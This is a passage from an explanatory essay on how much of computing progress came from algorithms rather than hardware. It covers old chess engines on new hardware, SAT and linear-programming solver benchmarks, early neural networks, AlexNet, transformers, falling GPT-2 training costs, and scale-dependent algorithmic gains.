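Doubling the computing power adds 335 points at the bottom of this range and 14 at the top. Hippke moved his date for when a home computer running a modern program could have reached Kasparov's level from 1994 to 1997, which he thought was closer to the truth. With the programs available at the time, home computers didn't reach that level until about 2006, so the gap was still about ten years.

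But a good desktop computer from the mid-1990s was probably enough to play at a rating of 2850, judging by his own numbers. That rating takes about 83,000 nodes per move, by interpolation from the table. He lists a 75-megahertz Pentium from 1995 at 6,200 nodes a second, so it would need about 13 seconds per move, and players in a match like Kasparov's have about three minutes. Even if that benchmark is several times too high, the Pentium would have finished in time. The ratings are a bigger worry, because they come from fast games between programs and may not carry over exactly to slow games against people.

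### Old chess programs on new hardware

Newer chess programs might be better at any speed, or mainly at the speeds of the newer computers they were written for. Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, offered up to $10,000 for an experiment that could distinguish these possibilities. He wanted to know how little computing a new program needs to beat an old one running on old hardware, and how much an old program needs to compete with a new one running on modern hardware. The first number measures improvement at the job the old program was built for, while the second also includes adaptation to bigger computers.

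For the second number, Hippke chose Rebel 6, a mid-1990s version of a program that had won the world computer championship in 1992. Hippke's *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) reports that Rebel lost all 1,000 games of an overnight trial against Stockfish, which made the gap impossible to measure. He later rented a server and ran 1,911 games with 128 MB of memory for each program. Rebel drew 18 and lost the rest, which put it about 941 points behind Stockfish 13.

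Rebel's rating was about 2689 on modern hardware and 2415 on a 90-megahertz Pentium, so 25 years of better hardware had given it 274 points. Hardware alone closed 23% of the 1,215-point gap between Rebel on the Pentium and Stockfish 13 on a modern computer. To match Stockfish 13 on the same laptop, Rebel needed 21 seconds per move against Stockfish's 0.026, or 800 times as long.

Hippke also compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. The older version needed 32 times as much computing to match the newer one. Over the same period, processors priced under $1,000 became about eight times faster at running Stockfish.

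Christiano found that hardware mattered more than software for reaching the 1995 level of play, although these results make software look much more important. His benchmark was Fritz, which won the world computer championship that year. A team could have won that championship with about a fiftieth of the computing by using Stockfish 8, or at less than a thousandth of the cost by running the old program on modern hardware. Software matters more at the 2015 level, because no affordable amount of computing makes a 1995 program play that well.

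Even for one game, no single number measures how much software improved. The factor of 50 is the better guide to how much a later algorithm helps an existing machine, because it holds the task and the level of play fixed. Christiano notes that the factor would be far larger for Deep Blue, which used a supercomputer to reach a level that Stockfish reaches on a desktop.

### The SAT time leap

A chess program only has to play well, whereas a SAT solver must either find a setting of on/off switches that satisfies every rule or prove that none exists. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran old and new solvers on real computers, both old and new.

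The old solvers were Grasp (1996), zChaff (2001) and siege (2003), and the new ones were Glucose (2016), CaDiCaL (2019) and MapleSat19 (2019). The old computer was a 1999 PC with a 467-megahertz Pentium III, and the new one was a 2019 server. Each solver tried 200 puzzles, with 15 minutes and 512 MB of memory for each. The table gives the average number of puzzles that a solver finished.

| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
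|---|---|---|
| Solvers from 1996 to 2003 | 53 | 80 |
| Solvers from 2016 to 2019 | 94 | 191 |

The new solvers on the old computer did slightly better than the old solvers on the new computer. The two groups tie at 124 if a puzzle counts as solved when any of a group's three solvers finishes it. On these puzzles, about twenty years of programming improved results roughly as much as twenty years of better chips.

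Individual solvers differed widely in how much they gained from the new computer. MapleSat19, which won the 2019 SAT Race, solved the most puzzles on the new computer, 195. On the old one it solved 77, fewer than either of the other new solvers and only four more than Grasp, which was 23 years older. Fichte and colleagues had no good explanation for MapleSat19's poor result on the old computer but suspected that its programmers had tuned it heavily for modern hardware. Grasp solved only 76 puzzles on the new computer, up from 73 on the old one, while siege went from 37 to 93.

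In the early 1990s, most solvers that could prove a puzzle impossible used a method called DPLL. They tried a setting for one switch, followed its consequences and backed up when they reached a contradiction. A solver called Grasp also learned a new rule from each contradiction, as CDCL solvers still do. Later solvers such as zChaff were much faster, partly because they checked a rule only when one of two chosen switches in it changed.

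The computer scientist Donald Knuth has written versions of both methods in the same style, which makes them easier to compare. On the 1999 computer, his DPLL solver finished 6 puzzles and his CDCL solver 31. On the 2019 computer, they finished 4 and 98, so the better hardware did not help plain DPLL. It did help when another program simplified the puzzles first, and DPLL then went from 4 puzzles to 45, more than CDCL could solve on the old machine.

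Fichte and colleagues chose puzzles that were neither too easy for the new solvers nor too hard for the old ones. They rejected the newest competition puzzles partly because some were too large for the 1999 PC. A different choice could have changed the result in either direction, since large puzzles favor new hardware and difficult ones favor new solvers.

Progress also continued after CDCL arrived. Biere, who wrote CaDiCaL, quotes some prominent researchers as claiming that SAT solving had seen no major performance breakthrough in almost two decades. To check this, *The SAT Museum* (Biere, Fleury and colleagues, 2023) ran competition winners from 1992 to 2022 on the same hardware. On the puzzles from the 2002 competition, the winners from 2019 to 2022 took the top four places and the 1992 winner came last. None of these solvers had a worst-case guarantee like that of the 3-SAT algorithms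 of 2026.

### Linear and integer programming

The most famous figure for progress in algorithms comes from linear programming, a method of finding the best plan when costs and limits are all weighted sums. A factory might use it to find the cheapest schedule that fills its orders. *Designing a Digital Future* (2010), a report by PCAST, the US president's scientific advisers, popularized the figure. A passage quoted in the blog post *Algorithms vs Moore's Law* (2015) describes a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003, which is 43 million times faster. The advisers attributed a factor of about 1,000 to processors and about 43,000 to algorithms.

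The larger number comes from a test of one problem on one computer, a 2-gigahertz Pentium 4. According to slides by Gurobi (2017), a company that sells optimisation software, the 1988 version of a program called CPLEX took 29.8 days, the 1997 version took 1.5 hours and the 2003 version took 59.1 seconds. The 2003 version was therefore about 43,500 times as fast as the 1988 one.

Nobody seems to have measured the 82 years, which is 29.8 days multiplied by 1,000. A desktop computer from 1988 couldn't have held the problem in memory. The problem has about 1.6 million variables, and in 1999 the largest problem that one well-equipped PC with 512 MB of memory could handle had 1.7 million. The figure therefore shows how slowly an old algorithm runs on newer hardware, and is not evidence that the 2003 algorithm would have worked on a 1988 machine.

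Linear programming is an extreme case. Robert Bixby concluded that machines and algorithms for linear programming had each become about a thousand times faster over roughly the decade before 2001 (cited in Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022, *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*).

Koch and colleagues compared the best commercial programs from around 2001 with the best from 2020. To estimate the contribution of hardware, they ran the same old program on an 870-megahertz Pentium III and on a desktop processor from about 2019. It ran about 20 times faster on the newer processor. On the same modern computer, the new programs were about nine times faster than the old ones on linear problems and about 50 times faster on mixed-integer problems, in which some quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of lorries to send.

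Requiring whole numbers in the solution makes these problems much harder, because the program may have to split a problem into a huge number of smaller ones. The new programs avoid most of the splitting. On one problem, bell5, the old program examined 687,056 subproblems, while the new one examined 915. The new program also ran on a faster computer, and the time fell from almost seven minutes to 0.03 seconds.

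The 50-fold figure covers only problems that both generations could solve. The old programs failed on 149 of 240 problems in a standard collection, even with a day on a modern computer. The new ones solved those 149 in a geometric mean of 104 seconds. Koch and colleagues declined to turn this into a speed-up, because the result would depend on how long they let the old programs run and how heavily they penalised a failure. Different choices gave speed-up factors from 37 to 8,125.

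Faster computers would have helped the old programs only a little. Just 14 of the problems took them between two hours and a day, so a computer twelve times as fast would have brought 14 more problems within a two-hour limit. The old programs either solved the rest in under two hours or couldn't solve them within a day.

But one part of the field made no progress in software. The 2000 and 2019 versions of network simplex, a method in CPLEX that finds the cheapest way to send goods through a network, took the same number of steps on every test problem and ran equally fast on the same computer, so the whole 20-fold improvement in that case came from hardware.

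Memory also set limits that better algorithms didn't remove. In 2008 researchers published a linear problem with 29 million variables that needed about 256 GB of memory with the methods of the time. The first person to solve it, in 2009, used a program that kept data outside main memory and ran for 139 days. Newer programs solved it in 16.5 hours on a machine with 2,000 GB of memory. Ordinary 32-bit computers in 2001 could address only 4 GB.

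### A survey of 113 kinds of problem

Chess, SAT and linear programming attracted a lot of effort, and people tend to cite them because the progress was impressive. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) tried to avoid this bias by using 57 textbooks to list the problems that computer scientists consider important. They found 113 families of algorithms, each solving one problem, such as sorting a list. They then used more than 1,137 research papers to trace how the worst-case running time of the best algorithm in each family improved.

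Nearly half the algorithm families had improved little or not at all. Some had reached the theoretical optimum and could not improve further. But 14% had improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, usually because someone had replaced an exponential method with a polynomial one. For instance, the obvious method for finding the best arrangement of a search tree takes exponential time. In 1971 Knuth reduced this to n^3, and T. C. Hu and Alan Tucker reduced it to n log n.

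Algorithms have improved more for large problems than for small ones. The share of algorithm families that had improved faster than hardware was 18% for a thousand items of data, 30% for a million and 43% for a billion. Searching for the nearest neighbour of a data point became 15 times faster for 100 points and about 4 million times faster for 100 million. An old computer that could hold only small problems would therefore have gained much less from the same discoveries.

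Sherry and Thompson's figures leave out constant factors, so they could overstate the gains from galactic algorithms. Sherry and Thompson checked this by counting the actual steps in 65% of the families, and found almost no tendency for newer algorithms to have larger constants. The families they couldn't check may be worse. More importantly, the figures count only exact methods with a guaranteed answer, and only improvements in the worst case. This leaves out most of the progress in chess programs and SAT solvers, as well as neural networks.

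### Could anyone have written these programs at the time?

Even if a modern program can run on an old computer, researchers may have needed a newer computer to discover it. Hanson raises this possibility in *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms?* (2013), where he asks why software and hardware had improved at similar rates. One of his explanations is that there are always plenty of ideas for better algorithms, but researchers can't explore most of them until computers get faster. He later added another explanation, that people may already know better algorithms whose fixed overhead is too high for small machines.

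Chess fits the first explanation well. Stockfish's programmers test changes by playing thousands of fast games, because the effect of one change is usually too small to see in a few. According to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, a good desktop processor from 2021 searches 71 million nodes a second, about 11,500 times as many as the 75-megahertz Pentium from 1995. A test that takes an hour on the newer processor would have taken about 16 months on the Pentium. Programmers in 1995 could have used shorter games or more computers, but they still couldn't have done nearly as much testing. A computer that could run Stockfish 8 would have been far too slow to develop it this way.

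The programs may also contain knowledge that only large computers could produce. Christiano wanted to exclude such knowledge, or at least measure its effect, if producing it took more computing than people could have afforded at the time. A reader gave the example of KataGo, a Go program that plays as a strong amateur on a single processor core even when it uses its neural network with almost no search. Older Go programs couldn't play that well even on large clusters. But the reader thought that training the network on twenty-year-old hardware was implausible.

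On the other hand, Hippke's experiment may understate what old computers could have done, because nobody now spends years making a chess program as strong as possible on a 486. Schröder, who wrote the chess program Rebel when computers were far slower, reports in *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List* that in a leading championship for chess programs, Stockfish may run 512 threads at once and Leela has eight graphics cards. Hippke guessed that adapting Stockfish 8 properly to old hardware would make it a few times faster.

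Some discoveries needed hardly any computing. Hu and Tucker found their method for search trees through mathematics, and a faster computer would have helped little. Hanson's first explanation also implied that algorithms for single processors would improve more slowly once those processors stopped getting much faster. The evidence is mixed. Sherry and Thompson found that improvements became rarer after the 1970s, well before that happened. Koch and colleagues found that integer programming algorithms were still improving with every release in 2020, although gains from hardware had mostly stopped. This doesn't rule out Hanson's explanation, because researchers could by then test their ideas on many processors at once.

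The hindsight objection is therefore weak for programs that people can work out on paper but strong for those they improve by trial and error, which is how machine learning has mostly progressed. The objection is a reason to think it less likely that somebody will find an algorithm for intelligence that runs on far less hardware than researchers use today. It doesn't affect whether existing chips could run such an algorithm if somebody found it.

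Hippke expected future algorithms to use today's hardware 100 to 1,000 times more efficiently, so a system that needs 1,000 H100s would need only one to ten. The other cases don't support such a specific forecast. On the same hardware, two decades of work made linear programming 9 times faster and integer programming about 50 times faster, but didn't speed up network simplex. Chess may also be unusual. Another reader of Christiano's post argued that chess has a long, smooth record because its progress came from many small tricks, and that a field with one great discovery would look different.

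AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* looked at the best program's rating in each year from 1984 to 2018 and found no jump as large as ten years of normal progress. The largest, in 2008, was equal to four years, and part of it came from the testers' switch to faster computers. The ten-year gap that Hippke measured built up over two decades of gradual improvement, not through a single breakthrough.

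## Did neural networks have to wait for faster hardware?

Home computers were fast enough for champion-level chess about ten years before anyone wrote the program. With neural networks, the method seems to have come before the hardware. Their training method was well known by 1986, but they didn't take over image recognition until 2012, and people usually blame slow computers for the delay. Early critics of neural networks had made the same complaint before the method was well known. Indiana University's *History of deep learning (and some videos)* lists it among the objections of Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert.

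To train a neural network by backpropagation, a computer runs an example through the network and compares the output with the right answer. It then works backwards, layer by layer, to find how much each weight contributed to the error and which way to adjust it. Several people had found versions of this method earlier, but David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it popular in 1986. The computers of the 1980s limited the number of examples and the size of the network.

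### The digit reader of 1989

In 1989 Yann LeCun's group at Bell Labs trained a network to read handwritten digits from zip codes. It had 9,760 parameters and went through 7,291 small images 23 times. Reading an image takes about 128,000 FLOP and learning from it takes three times that, so training required about 6 × 10^10 FLOP in total. This took three days on a Sun workstation, at about 250,000 useful operations a second. An H100 could in principle do the same arithmetic in about 0.06 milliseconds.

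In practice, no chip comes close to that. In *Deep Neural Nets*, Andrej Karpathy (2022) reproduced the network on a laptop in 90 seconds, about 3,000 times faster than the workstation. An A100, the H100's predecessor, was slower than the laptop. The network adjusts after each image, so training consists of 167,693 tiny steps that must run one after another. Karpathy thought that learning from all the images together could make training another 100 times faster, but that would mean changing the algorithm to suit the chip.

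The original images are apparently lost, so Karpathy shrank digits from a larger collection to the same size. His copy of the network made 82 mistakes on 2,007 test images, compared with 102 in 1989. He then added techniques developed since 1989, without making the network bigger.

| Change, keeping the earlier ones | Passes through the images | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the 1989 network | 23 | 82 |
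| A modern measure of error | 23 | 87 |
| AdamW, a newer rule for adjusting weights | 23 | 72 |
| Shifting images by up to a pixel to make new examples | 60 | 43 |
| Dropout (turning off random neurons in training) and simpler neurons | 80 | 32 |

Modern techniques cut the mistakes by about 60%, and the finished network would have run as fast as the original. Training it on the Sun workstation would have taken almost 12 days instead of three. The most useful change was shifting the images by a pixel, which researchers could have done in 1989.

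After that, Karpathy ran out of easy improvements. A transformer shrunk to the same size couldn't match the older design, and many other inventions matter only in much larger networks. More data did help, and with 50,000 training images the old techniques made 54 mistakes and the new ones made 24. Karpathy concluded that a time traveller to 1989 would eventually have needed a bigger computer. This was one person's hobby project, and somebody who spent years on it might get further, but avoiding a few more mistakes on digits wouldn't have enabled the Sun workstation to recognise photographs.

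Small neural networks didn't have to wait for faster hardware. By the late 1990s, machines using later versions of LeCun's network were reading a substantial share of American cheques.

### AlexNet and the gaming cards

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, at the University of Toronto, entered a network called AlexNet in the ImageNet contest, where programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. With five guesses per photograph, AlexNet was wrong 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry.

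AlexNet was recognisably the same kind of network as LeCun's, but it had 60 million parameters and learned from 1.2 million photographs. Training took five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580s, gaming cards that sold for about $500 each when released in 2010. It used about 5 × 10^17 FLOP, seven million times as much as the digit reader needed. The same training would have taken almost 60,000 years at the speed LeCun's group got from its Sun.

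Neural networks did have to wait for faster hardware, though not until 2012. In 1997 the supercomputer ASCI Red, which the US government had bought to simulate nuclear weapons, could do about 10^12 operations a second. At that speed, it could have done the arithmetic needed to train AlexNet in about five days. But it cost tens of millions of dollars, more than anyone would have spent on classifying photographs.

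Affordable hardware arrived about four years before AlexNet. A GTX 280, a gaming card from June 2008, had about 40% of the speed of a GTX 580, so two could have trained AlexNet in about two weeks. Their combined 2 GB of memory was probably just enough. The parameters and the other values stored for each one during training take up about 0.7 GB, and the intermediate results for a batch of 128 images take up about the same amount.

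Researchers also had the tools to program these cards. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, which let people write ordinary calculations for its graphics chips without having to express them as drawing commands. *CUDA Perceptron in 2008* (Tramel, 2025) describes an early experiment that ran one layer of a neural network on gaming cards. The faster card had 320 MB of memory and a rated speed of about 2.3 × 10^11 FLOP/s. Fourteen of them would have matched the combined rated speed of the two cards used to train AlexNet. By 2011 Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Switzerland were using gaming cards to train deep networks, one of which beat people at recognising traffic signs.

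Large collections of labelled photographs took longer to arrive. Fei-Fei Li's group published ImageNet in 2009, after paying tens of thousands of people online to check what was in the pictures, and the ImageNet contest began in 2010. Without a collection of that size, AlexNet, which had 60 million parameters, would mostly have memorised its training examples. Even with ImageNet, it overfitted badly until its designers added dropout, a technique Hinton's group described only in the summer of 2012.

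The graphics cards and tools were therefore ready by 2008, and the labelled photographs by 2010. When AlexNet appeared in 2012, everything it needed except the finished method had existed for about two years, and it would have been about four if somebody had paid for the labelling sooner. Both gaps are far shorter than the 26 years between the popular version of backpropagation and AlexNet.

There was still a hardware overhang. A GTX 580 could classify a few hundred photographs a second with the trained network, and by 2012 Nvidia had sold hundreds of millions of chips that could run CUDA programs. Google hired the Toronto team in March 2013 and, without having to wait for new chips, launched a photo search that May using a similar network.

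AlexNet also left much room for larger training runs. It had used two graphics chips, and a month after the contest, Titan, a supercomputer with 18,688 Nvidia graphics chips, became the fastest in the world. By late 2017, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero had used several hundred thousand times as much training compute as AlexNet. Chips had improved far less than that in five years, so most of the increase came from using more of them for longer. The money had been available before, but people had little reason to spend it on neural networks.

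### The hardware lottery

Nvidia designed its gaming cards for graphics. A game has to do the same calculation for millions of pixels, and a chip that does this quickly also happens to be good at the matrix multiplication that neural networks need. Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals.

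For decades, chip makers concentrated on general-purpose processors, which suited neural networks poorly because they run long sequences of varied instructions quickly but do relatively few operations at once. Some laboratories, including LeCun's colleagues at Bell Labs, built special chips for neural networks in the 1980s and 1990s. But the market was small, and ordinary processors improved so fast that a special chip soon lost its advantage. The benefit of suitable hardware became obvious later. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats, among other things, and a year later other researchers did similar work with a few machines full of graphics chips.

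Ideas held back by today's hardware are harder to identify. One candidate is the capsule network, which Hinton and colleagues designed to keep track of how the parts of an object fit together. In 2019 Paul Barham and Michael Isard, of Google, found that its unusual operations ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but badly on AI chips. That doesn't prove that capsule networks would have succeeded on better-suited chips. Hooker's argument always has this problem, because it is hard to tell an idea that failed for lack of suitable hardware from a bad one.

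The hardware lottery could make the missing algorithm for intelligence either harder or easier to run. The AI chips of 2026 are much more specialised than the gaming cards of 2012. An algorithm that jumped around in memory, or took a long series of short steps, might run at 1% of their rated speed, and a million chips would then do only as much work as ten thousand at their rated speed. But researchers test their ideas on the chips they have and tend to keep the ones that run fast. An algorithm they find by experiment will therefore probably suit those chips, though one worked out on paper or copied from the brain might not.

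### Why the transformer suited the chips

In 2017 eight researchers, most of them at Google, published the transformer, designed partly to make better use of parallel hardware. Its main rival for language was the recurrent network. The defining feature of a recurrent network, according to lecture notes from the University of Utah, is that a layer's output becomes part of its next input. The network processes a text one token at a time and carries forward a summary of the earlier tokens, so it can't process the thousandth token until it has finished the previous 999.

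A transformer compares each token directly with the earlier ones. During training, the whole text is already available, so the chip can process all the tokens at once.

Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens and the network represents each as a list of 1,000 numbers. A simple recurrent layer does about a million multiplications per token, or a billion for the text. The transformer compares a million pairs of tokens, with 1,000 multiplications per pair, which is also a billion. An H100 could do that much arithmetic in about two microseconds. But the recurrent layer has to do it in 1,000 steps, one after another. If each step takes at least five microseconds, the text takes at least five milliseconds, or 2,500 times as long.

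Programmers can recover much of the loss by training on many texts side by side, if there is enough memory. On longer texts, the transformer also needs more arithmetic than the recurrent layer. At 100,000 tokens, its comparisons take 100 times as many multiplications. The transformer's advantage, which grows with scale, therefore doesn't come simply from doing fewer operations. Newer recurrent designs such as Mamba (2023) avoid the recurrent layer's drawback by processing a whole text in parallel during training.

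The transformer could have been trained on older hardware than its inventors used. They trained the smaller of their two main translation models in 12 hours on eight Nvidia P100s, chips from 2016. The two gaming cards used to train AlexNet would have taken about two weeks. Finding the design would have been harder, because the inventors' experiments would have taken at least five months on those two cards.

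A much smaller transformer can run on very limited hardware. Gwern's *'AI hardware' directory* lists a 2026 project that runs one with 25,000 parameters on a Commodore 64, a home computer from 1982. That model has more than twice as many parameters as LeCun's digit reader, but it is far less capable than a modern chatbot. Useful language models needed far more parameters and text, and therefore more computing power.

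### From $43,000 to $40

That requirement has fallen steeply since. In 2019 OpenAI trained GPT-2, a transformer with about 1.5 billion parameters that could write several plausible paragraphs. The *Leaderboard* of nanochat, a project by Karpathy, records how quickly people can now train a model that does at least as well as GPT-2 on a set of 22 tests. Renting eight H100 GPUs costs about $24 an hour, according to nanochat, which is also the source for the later prices here.

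| Date | Hardware | Training time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 32 Google TPU v3s | 168 hours | $43,000 |
| 29 January 2026 | 8 H100s | 3.04 hours | $73 |
| 9 March 2026 | 8 H100s | 1.80 hours | $43 |
| 14 March 2026 | 8 H100s | 1.65 hours | $40 |

The last time comes from RepoPilot, a site that summarises code repositories. The cost had fallen more than a thousandfold in seven years. In January, Karpathy had calculated a 600-fold fall, or about 2.5-fold a year, in a note that Willison (2026) quotes. The 9 March record came from improvements that an AI agent found on a smaller model without human help. These also worked on the larger model and cut the time from 2.02 hours.

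These prices include the benefit of cheaper chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure for better methods alone, a 700-fold fall from 2019 to 2026 in the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. The paper uses this as a simple measure of the compute needed, although it is a fall in training time. In April 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, cited Parker Whitfill's estimate of a 707-fold fall on fixed hardware. Some of that fall comes from doing the same operations faster, for example by using numbers stored in fewer bits.

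The number of FLOP has fallen much less. METR reports that Whitfill and another researcher, Hans Gundlach, both found a fall of about 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year, or 27- to 41-fold over seven years. Gundlach's post *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* suggests where the rest came from. He attributes roughly 30-fold to better methods with the same data, 10-fold to better data and better use of it, and a little over twofold to software that kept the chips busier before 2024. These multiply to nearly 700-fold. He warns that some of the inputs could easily be wrong by a factor of four, so the close agreement is partly luck.

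Most of the detailed evidence comes from a race to train the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to a fixed loss on eight H100s. METR found that 36 contributors cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes between May 2024 and March 2026. Many records came from ordinary engineering, such as switching to a newer software library. Others came from new ideas, including Muon, a rule for adjusting weights that was later used to train two much larger Chinese models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

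The improvements took little labor. In July, METR (2026) interviewed two of the most prolific contributors and estimated that each 1% improvement took about 16 hours. At that rate, the progress from January 2025 to March 2026, when the time fell from 214 seconds to 86, took about 1,500 hours, or less than a year of one person's work. METR considers its estimate very uncertain.

*N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) set the current record on 28 October 2026, cutting the training time from 39.9 seconds to 6.7. At $24 an hour, 6.7 seconds of computing costs about 4.5 cents, while the original 45 minutes would have cost $18. This one step made training about six times faster, slightly more than the combined speedup from all the other records since January 2025.

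Brunborg noticed that the machine's ordinary processors had been mostly idle throughout the race, and used them to build a table of which tokens tend to follow each short sequence in the training text. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. On some passages that appear only a few times in the text, including lines from *Moby-Dick*, the loss fell from between 3.4 and 4.6 to below 0.2, though most of the gain came from more ordinary phrases. But the result is more than a small network, because it also needs a table built from 37 billion tokens. The method saves arithmetic by using more memory, so it would be a poor choice for a machine with little memory to spare.

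### Training GPT-2 on older machines

The low cost of training GPT-2 today does not settle whether it had to wait for the hardware of 2019. Karpathy's run of January 2026 used 4.3 × 10^19 FLOP. Each of the 32 TPUs that OpenAI rented in 2019 had a rated speed of about 4.2 × 10^14 FLOP/s. At 40% of that speed, one TPU could have done Karpathy's run in three days for about $570, whereas OpenAI used all 32 for a week.

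The hardware of 2012 might have been enough to train GPT-2 too, about seven years before GPT-2 appeared. If 32 GTX 580s, costing about $16,000, had each worked as efficiently as the two used to train AlexNet, they could have done the arithmetic in about a month. Their combined 96 GB of memory was enough for the model and the other numbers needed in training. Slow connections between computers would have made the training take longer, but a well-funded university group could have afforded it.

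However, the calculation relies heavily on later knowledge. Karpathy trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages that a program had selected for their educational value. Its developers trained that program on ratings from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which took about 150,000 times as much computing to train as Karpathy's model. Somebody in 2012 would have had to choose the text some other way. Gundlach suspects that using the same amount of better text made training two to four times as efficient, so without it the 32 gaming cards might have needed two to four months.

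## Does a better algorithm help small computers as much as large ones?

GPT-2 is small by current standards. Training Grok 4 took about ten million times as much computing as Karpathy's GPT-2 run of January 2026, and the methods that made GPT-2 so cheap to train might save far more or far less at that scale. Similarly, the missing algorithm for intelligence could transform what the largest clusters can do and still be of little use on one graphics card.

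Researchers measure an improvement by its compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much training compute the old algorithm needs to match the new one. The single number they often give, such as "twice as efficient", is correct only if the gain is the same at every scale.

### The gain as a function of compute

If the old algorithm trains with C FLOP, the new algorithm reaches the same performance with C ÷ f(C) FLOP, where f(C) is the gain. An improvement is scale-dependent if f(C) changes with C.

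For language models, performance usually means the loss. Part of the loss is irreducible, because nobody can predict every next word of a text. The rest falls roughly as a power of training compute. Suppose the reducible loss is aC^(−α) under the old algorithm and bC^(−β) under the new one. To find the gain, we set the two equal, with the new algorithm using less compute:

b(C ÷ f)^(−β) = aC^(−α)

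f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β)

If the exponents α and β are equal, C cancels and the gain is constant. If β is larger, the new algorithm's loss falls faster, and the gain grows with compute.

For example, if α/β is 0.8, the gain grows as C^0.2, or tenfold for every 100,000-fold increase in compute. A method with a gain of 3 at 10^16 FLOP would have a gain of 30 at 10^21 and 300 at 10^26. Below about 4 × 10^13 FLOP, the gain would be less than 1, making the method worse than the one it replaced.

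In this formula, C is the old algorithm's budget. But the owner of a cluster wants to know how much more computing the old algorithm would need to match the new one running on that cluster. That gain grows as the new algorithm's budget raised to the power β/α − 1. In the example the exponent is 0.25, so the gain rises tenfold for every 10,000-fold increase in that budget.

An algorithm that reduces the compute needed to train a system also reduces the compute needed to run it, but by a smaller factor. Under Chinchilla scaling, the number of parameters in a language model grows with the square root of its training compute. If a new method reaches the same performance with a hundredth of the training compute and keeps the same balance of parameters and data, the model will have a tenth of the parameters and need about a tenth of the compute to run.

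### Transformers against older networks

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which improvements to language models depend on scale. A 2026 revision changed many of their numbers and lowered the total gain from 21,400 to 3,360. Commentary from before the revision quotes the old figures.

The researchers first ran ablations, replacing one component of a working system with an older version and measuring how much more training the system then needed. On a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, most components made little difference. A newer way of encoding word positions gave a 1.44-fold gain, and a newer activation function gave 1.17. Moving the step that keeps the network's internal numbers in a steady range gave 1.87, and simplifying that step gave 1.09. Different schedules for slowing down the learning changed the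 result by less than 5%.

The gains also didn't multiply. The product of the separate gains, including the one from replacing an older type of network with the transformer, was 21.7, but the measured combined gain was 7.9. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to testing a Model T engine in a modern car. The car might run worse than a Model T did because its other parts don't suit the engine, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved. Combining the gains from a long list of published improvements probably exaggerates progress in the same way.

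They then trained networks of different sizes to see how the gains changed with scale. The older network was an LSTM (long short-term memory), the standard recurrent network for language before the transformer. Its reducible loss fell with compute C as C^(−0.067), while the transformer's fell as C^(−0.093). The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. With these exponents, the transformer's advantage in compute grows tenfold each time its own compute grows about 380-fold.

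Replacing several of the transformer's newer components with versions from around 2017 barely changed the exponent, from 0.093 to 0.089. Gundlach and colleagues therefore treat the gain from those components as constant.

Gundlach and colleagues' other scale-dependent improvement is a correction to a rule for dividing compute between model size and training text. In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan advised developers to use most of any extra compute for bigger models. With ten times the compute, their rule makes the model 5.4 times larger but uses only 1.9 times as much text. The corrected rule, Chinchilla scaling, increases both about 3.2 times. The two rules are similarly efficient at the scales Kaplan's team tested, but differ more at larger ones. Gundlach and colleagues' formula gives an efficiency gain of about 1.2 times at 10^20 FLOP, 3.7 times at 1.3 × 10^22 and 46 times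 at 10^25. These gains assume that developers followed Kaplan's rule exactly until 2022, and for many models nobody outside the company knows whether they did.

They extended these curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the training compute of a typical notable model in 2023; the largest models used more.

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Does it grow with compute? |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to a transformer trained by Kaplan's rule | 352 | Yes |
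| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7 | Yes |
| Mixture-of-experts models and smaller components | 2.6 | Treated as constant |
| All together | 3,360 | Yes |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale, the usual way to divide up gains that multiply. At 10^16 FLOP, which an H100 can do in under a minute, the same decade of research gives a total gain of only about 20-fold. Gundlach and colleagues point out that this is less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law would give over ten years.

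The total of 3,360 fits their curves only if the 2023 model is the one trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. An LSTM would then have needed about 4 × 10^25 FLOP to match it. If the LSTM is instead the one trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the curves give a gain of roughly 600.

The larger problem is that the conclusion extrapolates far beyond the experiments. The largest networks had fewer than 30 million parameters and took roughly 10^17 FLOP to train, so the 2023 figures lie about five orders of magnitude beyond the data. Even if the curves are exactly right at 10^16 FLOP, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860 if the true difference between the exponents is up to 25% smaller or larger than the measured one. The LSTM might also scale better with more careful tuning. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on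 scaling LSTMs.

It seems fairly certain that the gain grows, because it more than tripled within the range of the experiments, and a 2021 study of speech models also found that transformers scale better than LSTMs. The factor of 3,360 is much less certain.

### Progress that depends on the starting point

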